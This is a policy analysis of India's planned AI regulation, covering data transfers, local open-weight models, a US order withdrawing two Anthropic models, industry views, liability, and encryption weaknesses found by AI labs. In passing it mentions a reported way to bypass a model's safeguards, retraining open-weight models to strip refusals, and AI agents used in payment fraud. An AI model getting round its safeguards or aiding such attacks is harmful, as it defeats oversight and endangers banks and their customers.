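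The DPDP Act will do little to stop the letters leaving. It allows transfers of personal data abroad by default. The government can restrict transfers to countries it names, but the government does not appear to have named any. Under the 2025 rules, it can also set conditions on giving personal data to foreign governments and order the most important data-handling companies to keep specified kinds of data in India. These provisions, like the Act's main duties, take effect only in May 2027. Stricter sector rules still apply, such as the RBI's 2018 requirement that companies store payment data in India.

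The Act will cover a foreign chatbot company that serves people in India, so the company will have duties towards the people named in the letters. The department could also be breaching the Act, because an organisation that hands personal data to an outside processor generally needs a valid contract, and a clerk's free account may not count as one. But the government can exempt state bodies from much of the Act.

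A larger gap is that the Act protects only personal data. It would not apply if the clerk had pasted in the source code of the state's tax system or the engineering plans of a dam, though that leak might do India far more damage. Official secrets laws might apply, but only after somebody had noticed the leak. A rule on which tools officials may use is more practical for such material than a data-protection law.

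### What a local open-weight model solves

The department could instead download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run the model on its own server, so the letters would never leave the building. The model's developer couldn't read them, train on them or cut off the service. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This loss of control is dangerous when the user is a criminal, but useful to a government that fears losing access.

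Whether the cost is reasonable depends on how many people use the model. A model with 105 billion parameters, the size of Sarvam's larger one, takes up about 210 gigabytes if each parameter occupies two bytes. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the department would need at least three and probably four. At the 140 rupees an hour that Business Standard gives for an H100 under the mission, running four all year would cost about 4.9 million rupees. A department with thousands of daily users would find that cheap, but it would be hard to justify for an office with ten. Compressing the parameters would reduce the cost, usually with some loss of quality.

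Small offices could share a server run by an Indian company. Their data would still go to an outside firm, but one subject to Indian courts and regulators.

Running a model locally keeps the data in India but doesn't make the model better or safer. The model would still invent facts in the summary. A Chinese model might also give Beijing's view of the disputed border, and nobody can reliably find such a slant, or a hidden security flaw, by inspecting the model's billions of numerical weights. The department would have to secure the server itself, and a badly protected server in Lucknow is easier to break into than a well-protected one abroad. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals to help with crime, and no company is watching for misuse.

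"Open-weight" is also a weaker standard than "open source" in the usual sense. A developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code secret. India could then use and adapt the model but could not rebuild it or check what data it was trained on. The developer might also keep its next model private, leaving the department with the old one, which would fall further behind newer models over time.

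### The models that disappeared in June

The best evidence for sovereign AI (models, data and computing power that a country controls itself) is the US government's restriction of foreign access to two Anthropic models in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. It restored them on 1 July after agreeing to extra safeguards.

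Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and said that a report from Amazon about a way to bypass the model's safeguards had apparently prompted it. The US government had used no formal test or agreed threshold, so a customer in Bengaluru could not have predicted the decision.

It was not an isolated incident. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the US government shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models within weeks of a June executive order on "voluntary" oversight. Conner (2026) describes the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a licensing system in practice. The US government has not published the framework, and Conner asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the IndiaAI Safety Institute might be unable to test an American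 model before Indians start using it.

In India, the order made Raghavan's earlier warning of "technological colonisation" more credible, according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026). The article contrasts him with Nandan Nilekani, chairman of the software company Infosys, who had promoted India as the world's capital of AI use cases. Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, takes a position between them, arguing that India does not have to win the race to build models but must be a country "that cannot be switched off".

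The withdrawal did less harm than it might have. According to Anthropic's announcement, Fable 5 had been on general release only since 9 June, so few Indian firms can have come to depend on it in the three days before it was withdrawn. The order covered two models from one company and lasted 19 days. Cody argues that the order was hard to sustain because comparable models remained available elsewhere. An Indian firm that could switch suppliers would have lost some quality and perhaps a few days' work. A longer order covering every American developer would do much more harm, and is easier to imagine after the June one.

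### The costs of building at home

An Indian model protects against a foreign order only if India can also get chips. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported in August that the Indian data-centre company planned to order 50,000 of those GPUs and another 45,000 of an existing type. This one private order covers more than twice as many GPUs as the mission had in March, all from an American company whose exports the US government can restrict. Access to a model on a foreign server can end suddenly, but chips already in India would keep working if exports stopped, giving the country some years to find replacements.

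Indian developers have less money and fewer skilled people than the leading American and Chinese ones, and the mission spreads these thinly across 12 startups. Several of the startups work on speech or on models for many Indian languages, so they may be paying separately for similar data. Competition has advantages, since nobody knew in 2024 which team would do best and a single national project might have failed. But there is less reason to have so many separate models once some are clearly ahead.

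Foreign developers also have a long lead. Sarvam plans a model with a trillion parameters for uses such as coding and cybersecurity, which Raghavan says smaller models can't handle. If that model is good but a year behind the best foreign ones, a defence ministry that refused foreign models would be searching its software for flaws with a weaker tool than its attackers have. A complete ban would do the most harm in some of the sectors where officials are considering it. The ministry could reduce that harm by running a strong open-weight model on computers with no outside connection.

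The argument for Indian models is stronger where foreign companies have little reason to serve users well. Raghavan says 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language and that voice must come first. Hundreds of millions of Indians still use basic phones, and a farmer who speaks a dialect with few speakers is not a valuable customer for an American company. Training models also gives India engineers who know how models fail, which would help the government test foreign ones.

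Vaishnaw has not chosen between the two camps. On 6 November he told reporters that India was "very focused" on becoming "the application capital of the world". That goal is close to Nilekani's view and depends on having the best models from anywhere. The report that departments might have to avoid foreign models came three days later. The two aims are compatible if the government limits the restriction to a few critical uses, but they conflict if it applies to every state-run hospital and school.

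### How regulation could affect Indian developers

Indian developers would gain most from a law that put duties on whoever trains very large models. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and South Korea's threshold for extra safety duties is 10^26. An H100 performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so all 9.3 million of the mission's GPU-hours come to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The average project uses less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A similar rule in India would exempt almost all Indian developers, but it might also miss dangerous models trained efficiently.

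Testing duties without a threshold would favour large companies. If a safety test cost 20 million rupees, the expense would be negligible for Google but serious for a startup with 30 employees. The government could reduce this disadvantage by running a shared test service that is free for small firms.

A requirement to process sensitive data in India would help companies that have unsold GPU time or sell Indian models. It would hurt the many Indian firms that build products on foreign models, unless foreign developers agreed to run those models in Indian data centres. The rule would also need an exact definition of "sensitive", or cautious companies would treat all their data as sensitive.

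Liability is the hard question for open-weight models. Suppose an Indian startup publishes a speech model and a stranger uses it to clone voices for fraud. If the law made the startup pay for every such crime, Indian developers would stop publishing weights, and departments would have fewer models to run locally. If the law exempted the startup entirely, the startup would have no reason to test for this danger before publishing, and it can't do anything about it afterwards. Requiring developers to run reasonable tests before release, without making them liable for what strangers do afterwards, would avoid both problems.

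The government's other roles could make it a less impartial regulator. It was set to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, in a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth only $15 million to $30 million, but the government would also supply Sarvam's computing power, decide whether it can bid for public contracts and write the rules for its competitors. Parliament could deal with this by giving enforcement to a body outside MeitY and requiring the ministry to publish the criteria for its list of approved suppliers and its reasons for each rejection.

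## How industry and independent experts responded

Few people have responded publicly to the October plan, because there is no text to respond to. According to Hindustan Times, MeitY had not published the consultation paper by 6 December, and press accounts of Vaishnaw's speeches mention no specific duty that companies could support or oppose. Most of what executives, lawyers and academics said about AI regulation in India that autumn was about other topics, such as an American safety pact or the 2025 guidelines, and some of it predated his speeches.

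### Remarks after the announcement

Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telecom company Bharti Airtel, came closest to responding directly. At a Bloomberg conference on 14 October, he mentioned that India was putting out a consultation paper and said it would be "foolish" to wait for an "accident" before acting, according to Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026). He did not want to stifle AI, but he cited cases of AI agents running "rogue" and called for a global regulatory framework like aviation's. He gave little idea of which rules he would want in India.

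Airtel operates in more than a dozen African countries as well as India, so common international rules would save it money. A general Indian law could give it a second set of duties, since its sector's regulator, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), published its own draft AI guidelines on 30 October (Rai 2026, *TRAI & AI*).

The day before Mittal spoke, Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India and South Asia, praised India's "very smart approach" of regulating without stifling innovation and investment. He expected this balance to continue for a while. *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (IANS, 2026) mentions the consultation paper as background but does not quote Patel on it. He was praising the existing approach, which the planned law might change.

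IBM has a commercial interest in what the rules require. Patel said companies should know which data and models they use, keep the models up to date and be able to explain the results. IBM sells software for this, and he said Infosys had replaced its own governance system with IBM's. A law requiring businesses to document their use of AI would bring IBM customers, but heavy obligations on developers could cost it money because it also makes models.

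On 16 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, renewed a call for robust regulation of frontier AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). Clark contrasted President Trump, who opposed the idea, with China, which did not. The appeal was general and did not address India's plan. Such rules would cost Anthropic money, but they would also bind its competitors, and a large developer can afford to comply more easily than a new one.

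Press coverage of the minister's speeches does not appear to quote Google, Meta, OpenAI or the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), which had criticized the draft deepfake rules in 2025. The lack of quotes is only weak evidence that they have no view. They may have commented elsewhere, or they may have spoken to the ministry privately, since Vaishnaw said in June that it was already talking to industry.

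These companies' interests are easier to work out than their opinions. The table below lists each group's likely interests, inferred from how it makes money.

| Group | Possible gain from a new law | Possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign model developers, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Stable rules in place of sudden advisories | The cost of Indian tests, and liability for what customers do with their models |
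| Online platforms, including Meta's and other IAMAI members' | A clear limit on liability for users' AI content | More checks on uploads, or a narrower safe harbour |
| Software-services firms | Paid work helping clients to comply | Liability for systems they build on other companies' models |
| Indian model developers | Foreign rivals with the same duties | Testing costs that are high for their size |
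| Startups that build apps on foreign models | Better information about those models | Paperwork, and delays if developers release models late in India |

### Nasscom's requests

In 2026 Nasscom, the technology trade association, asked for practical guidance and public money. On 18 June it held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi with the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project, which deals with technology companies. Both wanted AI governance to move from principles to practice, according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). Participants discussed audits, benchmarks, impact assessments and ways for people to complain. Nasscom said rules should be "workable on the ground", which could apply to either a binding law or a voluntary code.

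In November, Nasscom asked for an "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme" in the 2027–28 budget, according to IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). The scheme would run for an initial three years and help companies develop and sell AI products and retrain their employees. MeitY and the finance ministry would design it together. Nasscom also wanted a cybersecurity programme for small firms and several tax changes. The IANS report does not mention the consultation paper.

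Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reported that Nasscom justified its request by saying AI is changing what clients want, how firms deliver technology work and how they charge for it. Many Indian software firms have traditionally billed for their engineers' time, so they earn less if AI lets one engineer do the work of three. For these firms, the fall in revenue is probably a more urgent problem than regulation. The scheme would also use public money to fund the skills training Vaishnaw called for, and Nasscom's members would naturally prefer that to a legal duty to pay for it themselves.

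### The American accord

The fullest account of what Indian industry wants from AI safety rules dates from 4 October, four days before the minister announced the paper. Press Trust of India had asked experts about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor their models, set up oversight teams, allow independent audits and involve their boards. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) explains that companies design the safety controls themselves, and internal and outside reviewers then examine them.

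The experts agreed that India should not copy the accord, but they wanted different things in its place:

- Srikanth Velamakanni, Nasscom's chairman and the chief executive of Fractal Group, wanted a domestic commitment that could lead to a global understanding on AI safety. He also said India needed binding rules.
- Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research wanted companies to test systems before deployment, accept independent audits, report serious problems and name the people responsible for AI risks.
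- Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat wanted AI that works reliably in Indian languages and does not exploit people who know little about it.
- Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the speech-AI startup Gnani.ai, wanted foreign frontier models to face the same rules as Indian ones.

Mandal's list is the easiest to turn into rules. It includes tests before deployment and reports of serious problems, which are not in the accord as Business Standard describes it. Gopalan's request would directly help Gnani.ai, because the company competes with foreign firms for customers.

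Velamakanni added that safety measures should not deny Indians access to frontier models. This was a current concern because the US government had restricted two Anthropic models in June. The Indian government said the US had since pledged to keep access open (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). But Indian rules could also delay access. Apple and Meta held back AI features from the European Union in 2024 and blamed its regulations. India has so many users that developers would be reluctant to stay away for long, but they might well launch there a few months late.

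Other analysts, quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), thought that spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences were more immediate concerns than frontier risks for India, which is not yet pushing the frontier. That is a good reason to give languages, fraud and jobs high priority, but not to ignore frontier models, because Indians use them too and an attacker abroad can use one against an Indian bank.

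The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, other countries will define AI safety for the developing world. India nominally has a safety institute already, a hub that works through partner organisations, so the article is best read as calling for one that tests models itself.

### Binding duties or voluntary ones

Velamakanni, the chairman of Nasscom, called voluntary measures "necessary but woefully insufficient". He pointed to medicines and aviation, where strong and technically competent regulators had improved safety without stopping innovation. His criticism is notable because none of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed in 2024 wanted a comprehensive AI law. It is unclear how many of the association's members agree with him.

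Several lawyers and academics had already reached a similar view. *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025) criticised the guidelines for relying largely on industry to regulate itself. In May 2026 the lawyer Pavan Duggal called for a dedicated AI law and a National AI Accountability Authority, according to *India Needs Dedicated AI Law to Tackle Emerging Risks* (2026). Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that by September, incidents involving AI agents had revived the debate over binding oversight and independent testing.

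Defenders of voluntary measures can reply that nobody yet knows how to test an AI agent reliably, and that companies can revise a code of practice in weeks. These points count somewhat against detailed technical rules but much less against a short, general duty to test. A voluntary promise is also weakest when a competitor is about to launch and the tests are not finished, which is when it matters most.

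The comparison with medicines also raises a problem for supporters of binding rules, because a law does little without inspectors who understand the product. India had drug laws in 2022, when the World Health Organization linked Indian-made cough syrups to the deaths of dozens of children in the Gambia. Qualified inspectors would be harder to find for AI, since experts on AI models are scarcer than chemists.

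The two sides differ, for example, on incident reporting. The 2025 guidelines proposed a national database to which companies could report without risking a penalty. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* argued that reporting should be mandatory and the database open to the public. If reporting is voluntary, the most honest company will have the longest list of incidents and look the most dangerous. Making every report public, however, gives companies a reason not to look for problems.

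Aviation, which both Mittal and Velamakanni cited, has a partial solution. Airlines must report serious accidents, and investigators publish their findings. Many countries also let pilots report near misses confidentially. MeitY could set up similar reporting for AI, drawing on existing Indian work. Ravindran, who led the committee behind the guidelines, co-wrote the discussion paper *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025).

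### The developer or the business that uses the model

Vaishnaw said industry should take primary responsibility, but he did not say how companies that train models and those that deploy them should share it. In July, *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* (ओझा, 2026) reported that the government might set a broad risk framework for companies launching new AI-based services in India. Those companies could include OpenAI or a ten-person firm that has built a legal-advice app on OpenAI's model.

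Businesses that use AI already find the regulatory position unclear. IMA India's *Rules of an Unruly Game*, which draws on interviews with executives, found that India lacks settled standards across sectors on liability for AI outputs and on explaining how models produce them. It also found that sector regulators were moving at very different speeds. A company in both banking and telecoms might therefore have detailed guidance for one business and none for the other.

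If a telecom operator uses a foreign model to block scam calls and the system starts blocking a rural hospital's calls to its patients, there is a case for holding the operator responsible. The operator decided how suspicious a call must be before the system blocks it, and it receives the complaints. The developer may not know that the hospital exists. Khanna's concern about Indian languages also supports holding the business that offers the service responsible, because a business offering a service in Bhojpuri is in the best position to find out whether it works in that language.

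But suppose the developer had updated the model the night before, and the number of blocked calls tripled. The operator changed nothing, and it cannot inspect the model or restore the old version. Making the operator pay for everything would give the developer little reason to be careful with updates.

Each company should have duties over what it controls. The developer could have to publish test results and warn customers before changing a model, and the operator could have to test the system on its own calls and quickly restore wrongly blocked numbers. This is close to the "graded" liability in the 2025 guidelines, except that a court could enforce it. TRAI could supervise the operator's share, but it has little power over a foreign developer.

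### Small firms

Gopalan's demand for a level playing field could mean that Indian rules should also apply to foreign models trained abroad, which few people in India would dispute. It could also mean identical duties for every company regardless of size, which could hurt the Indian startups the demand is supposed to help, since they can least afford the tests.

Exempting small firms would be a poor remedy because size is a bad measure of danger. A swindler can clone a voice just as well with a tool from a company of ten people as with one from a company of ten thousand. A better rule would depend on what a product can do, so that a small firm would have to check for the speaker's consent if it sold voice cloning but not if it sold crop advice. The government could then help with the cost. Nasscom's proposed cybersecurity programme would similarly use public money to help small companies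 meet a standard instead of excusing them from it.

### State power over speech and welfare

Digital-rights groups also appear to have said little about the October plan. The Internet Freedom Foundation, one of the best known in India, does not seem to have issued a statement. The groups' earlier objections to fast removal orders would apply to any new law that gave officials similar powers.

Pattanaik (2026) wrote *From Guidelines to Law* a week before the minister's speech, in response to the ministry's shift in July. The article calls for an AI law that holds the state to the same standard as business. It describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a state computer system, Samagra Vedika, wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name. Officials accepted the system's result, and thousands of other families also lost support.

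Amnesty International had raised the same problem in 2024, when it warned that automated welfare systems in India and elsewhere could wrongly exclude people. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) cited that warning in its report on the February summit. A law written around Vaishnaw's phrase about industry's responsibility could fail to help any of these families, because a government cut off their rice.

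Officials can fairly answer that welfare fraud takes food from poor families too, and that clerks who check eligibility by hand also make mistakes and sometimes take bribes. Those problems justify using software to find suspicious cases, but not stopping someone's rations before a person has reviewed the case and the family has had a chance to reply.

Pattanaik also objects that a single ministry makes India's binding AI rules without a vote in Parliament, so they are easy to issue and reverse. Parliament can cancel such rules, but they stay in force unless it does. In rules on speech, MeitY can therefore shorten a removal deadline or widen a definition before anyone outside the government has had much chance to object.

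The ministry's best defence is speed, since a fake video can start a riot long before Parliament could debate a bill. Being able to reverse rules easily has also protected companies. MeitY dropped its March 2024 permission requirement within about two weeks, while the same mistake in an Act might have lasted for years. But officials can bring back such a rule just as quickly. Parliament could keep most of the speed by letting MeitY issue urgent rules that lapse after a few months unless both houses approve them.

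## The missed deadline and the concern over advanced AI models

The month that Vaishnaw had allowed for the consultation paper ended on about 8 November, but MeitY had not published it. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the ministry had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. MeitY does not appear to have said publicly which developments it meant, or to have set a new date.

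The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concern over AI and encryption, but this does not show that encryption was the ministry's reason. US agencies issued their public warning about encryption on 2 December, more than three weeks after the 8 November deadline, so the warning can't explain why the paper wasn't ready on time. It might explain why MeitY was still holding the paper back in December.

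The ministry may simply have run out of time. On 8 October the minister spoke as if he had yet to ask it for the paper, and a month is a short time to write one and clear it with other departments. No official appears to have given this as a reason.

### What encryption protects in India

Encryption keeps information secret from anyone without the right key. Related techniques prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi and a city's electrical grid are among the things that depend on this kind of mathematics, according to Paoletto (2026) in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

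Suppose a customer in Nagpur pays a shop 500 rupees through UPI, India's instant payment system. In simplified form:

1. The customer's phone checks a digital signature to confirm that it has reached the real payment server and not an impostor.
2. The phone and the server agree on a secret key without ever sending it in readable form.
3. The phone encrypts the PIN and the payment instruction, so nobody on the network can read them or change the amount unnoticed.
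4. The customer's bank checks the PIN and moves the money.

Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system, relies on the same methods. When a ration shop scans a customer's fingerprint, the device encrypts the scan before sending it to be checked, and the identity authority digitally signs its answer to prevent forged confirmations. Digital signatures can also make contracts and official filings legally valid under the IT Act.

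The first two steps of the payment use public-key cryptography, which depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely slow to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product could take longer than the age of the universe. A mathematical weakness is a faster way to reverse the calculation. A bank can learn very little about its risk from the word "weakness" alone, because the risk depends on how much faster the reversal becomes. Cutting the time from a billion years to a million would matter only to mathematicians, but cutting it to a week could let an attacker read other people's messages or forge a bank's signature.

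### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software patch can't remove them, and users of the affected methods will have to switch to others.

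The companies said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the US standards institute. These newer standards are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day do some of the slow calculations quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

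Three US agencies gave a similar account on 2 December, saying the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). That wording does not rule out a danger to a few valuable targets, though nobody has published evidence of one. According to Paoletto, the US National Security Agency (NSA) did not specify which systems the discoveries affected.

Independent specialists were also fairly calm. Those quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) likewise concluded that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay,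 2026) reported, however, that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

Outsiders cannot check the companies' reassurance while the details stay secret, and both companies have a commercial reason to sound calm. Their timetable is better evidence of what they believe, because doing several years of engineering in a few months is expensive. They seem to think the older methods are safe today but don't want to rely on them for long.

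Separate research complicates the choice of a replacement. A few days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the most important post-quantum standards. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The companies said on 5 December that the newly disclosed weaknesses were unrelated to that work. The NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance. A bank should still move to those standards, but would be wise to buy systems that let it change the method again without replacing the hardware.

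### What Indian institutions have to change

Some information, such as fingerprints, medical records and diplomatic messages, needs protection now because it stays sensitive for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A customer can change a stolen UPI PIN but not a fingerprint, so a recording of today's Aadhaar traffic could still be useful to a thief or a foreign intelligence agency in 2040.

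Equipment also lasts a long time. The NSA told organisations that buying systems without quantum-resistant protection now could force them to replace hardware at high cost. An Indian bank that orders thousands of cash machines this winter may expect to use them for ten years.

Some of the changes will reach India through ordinary software updates. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among eight companies that publicly supported a faster transition, and their phones, browsers and cloud services handle a lot of Indian banking. Banks will have to deal with their own older systems, starting by identifying the cryptographic methods they use. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), MeitY's agency for cyber incidents, lists guidelines for making these inventories in its *Advisories*. The RBI has set up a committee, Q-SAFE, to examine stronger protection for financial transactions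 and sensitive data, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Threat* (2026).

None of this requires an AI law. The RBI can already order banks to replace their encryption, whether a person or an AI model found the weakness. Its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, would need little persuading, since *Fear is the key* (Aiyar, 2026) notes that he again singled out cyber risk as the greatest worry. If MeitY had encryption in mind, that is a weak reason to postpone a paper on AI regulation in general, though a good one to include a chapter on the companies whose models can find such weaknesses.

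### Why the deepfake rules are a poor model

India's deepfake rules work because social networks host the fake videos and want to keep their safe harbour. Very little of this applies to frontier models.

Most developers of advanced AI models are abroad, and they may not count as intermediaries under the IT Act. Even a clear duty can be hard to enforce against a foreign company. In 2022 CERT-In ordered providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and traffic, to keep records of their customers. Several large providers removed their servers from India but kept serving Indians from abroad. According to Kumar, Krishnan admitted this July that many VPN companies still do not register in India.

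The government has had more success when foreign software reaches Indians through a company it can influence. Kumar also reports that the government asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people had used them to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Viral videos had shown e-rickshaws stopping suddenly. The request was sensible, but it came after the harm and depended on somebody filming it. Removing a chatbot from the app stores also would not affect its website or its service for developers.

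People may not complain about harm from a frontier model until it is too late to prevent it. The person in a deepfake usually learns of it because other people have seen it. But if a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a state electricity company's software, the company may learn of the flaw only when the power fails. There is no post to label or remove, and blocking the criminal's account does not repair the software.

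Indian payment firms already face a milder version of this. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) reported on 5 November that hackers were using AI agents to break into systems and exploit payment platforms. The money went to accounts at several banks, and the thieves quickly moved or withdrew it. By 21 November the attacks had spread to technology companies that support government-linked payments, according to Prokerala's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026). The thieves alter the records or approvals behind a payment, so the money leaves through "legitimate payment processes" and the theft is hard to notice straight away. Better encryption would not stop this, because the bank's system encrypts and sends the fraudulent payment like any other.

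To prevent such harm, a regulator has to know what a model can do before criminals get it. That means testing the model before release, which requires the developer's cooperation. By contrast, MeitY can have a deepfake video removed without help from the company that made the video generator.

### What India could ask of developers

The encryption findings are a useful test case for the possible rules because models that nobody in India had used made a serious discovery.

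| Possible duty or agreement | What India would have learned about the encryption weaknesses | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers publish safety tests before offering a model in India | Nothing, because the companies had not released the models | Developers may launch late in India or stay away |
| Indian testers get access before release | Probably little, unless they included expert cryptographers and had months to work | Scarce staff, and the US government might object |
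| Developers report serious incidents to an Indian agency | Nothing until someone used a weakness in an attack | The developer may not know about the attack |
| Developers warn CERT-In about weaknesses that affect Indian systems | That the weaknesses existed and which systems to fix first | Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely |

The early warning looks the most useful for a discovery like this one. The two companies said they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They mentioned no other government. If India found out only when the public did, its banks and identity authority started work on the problem later than the American agencies did.

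The companies have a fair objection, since secrecy is the main protection until people have changed their systems. CERT-In could accept a limited warning, such as "stop buying equipment that uses this method", without an explanation of how to attack it. Even that would be sensitive, because a skilled mathematician would know from it where to look. The US government might refuse to let companies share the warning, and India probably could not override that refusal by statute. It would have to negotiate with Washington as well as with the companies.

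CERT-In could build on its 2022 directions under the IT Act, which require companies to report many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. But a laboratory's discovery about mathematics is not a cyber incident, so MeitY would need a new definition, and perhaps a new law, to cover it.

An agreement with American developers would also leave gaps because, as Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out, "American labs are not the only research labs." A Chinese company might find the same weakness and tell only Beijing. India would also gain little by demanding that companies stop looking for such weaknesses. The two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Indian banks are better off if the first company to find a weakness is one that reports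 it.

India's bargaining power comes mostly from its number of users and engineers. Developers want both, so India should be able to get their safety documents and some cooperation on testing, but it may not get access to an unreleased model if the US government objects. In July Krishnan noted that the US, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some frontier models, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June had shown that such regulation could cut off foreign customers.

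Krishnan has suggested a tougher approach to access. In September he proposed a strategy of "Mutually Assured Disruption" to make India less vulnerable to countries that deny it technology, while keeping its access to the best foreign technology, according to IANS's *India needs ‘mutually assured disruption’ strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). The phrase suggests that other countries would hesitate to cut India off if India could disrupt something they needed. That might help keep a service running, but it is less likely to secure confidential safety findings, which a company shares more readily with a government it trusts.

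### From cyber defence to testing models

The capacity the government has described publicly is mainly for defending computers. Prasada told the Lok Sabha in July that CERT-In uses AI to detect malicious web domains and had run large cybersecurity exercises, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. ANI's *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026) reports that CERT-In also has a certification programme in AI security. The agency has published guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems and a blueprint for defending against attackers who use AI to exploit flaws.

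Testing a frontier model takes some of the same skills. In one kind of test, evaluators build a copy of a payment system, plant 20 known flaws in it and count how many the model can find and exploit without help. If one version of a model finds two and the next finds 17, the evaluators know banks need to prepare before the newer version's release. People who have run exercises for Indian banks would be good at building realistic copies, and could include software American testers have never seen.

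But the evaluators also need a secure place to run the model, a lot of computing power and people who know how to get the best performance out of it. An unskilled tester may conclude that a model is harmless only because they prompted it badly. Models also change often, so a result from March may be out of date by June. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would be the natural body to do this work with CERT-In, perhaps starting with open-weight models, because it can download those without anyone's permission. It could then cite that work when asking foreign developers for earlier access to their models.

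Krishnan said in July that India had "no other option" but to build domestic capacity in AI and cybersecurity, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). He also wanted cybersecurity built into AI governance. His argument for domestic capacity is right about testing, because India can't judge a developer's safety claims without its own experts. An Indian frontier model would help train such experts, but India could start testing long before it had one.

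### Weighing the delay

There is a reasonable case for waiting. The minister's October list did not treat frontier models as a separate subject, and adding them changes what the ministry, MeitY, needs to ask. For a paper about uses of AI, it would seek the views of banks, hospitals and social networks. If the paper also covered dangerous abilities, MeitY would have to ask who may test a model, who pays and what happens if the model fails the test. Had it published the narrower paper in November, companies and campaigners might have spent weeks answering questions that it was about to rewrite, and an extra month matters little for a law that will probably take years.

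However, a consultation paper is easy to revise after it is published. In April MeitY added its proposal on continuous labels to a draft that was already out for comment, and extended the comment deadline. It could have published its questions on deepfakes, chatbots and liability in November and followed them with a second paper on frontier models. Commenters would have had to write twice, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with delaying the whole consultation.

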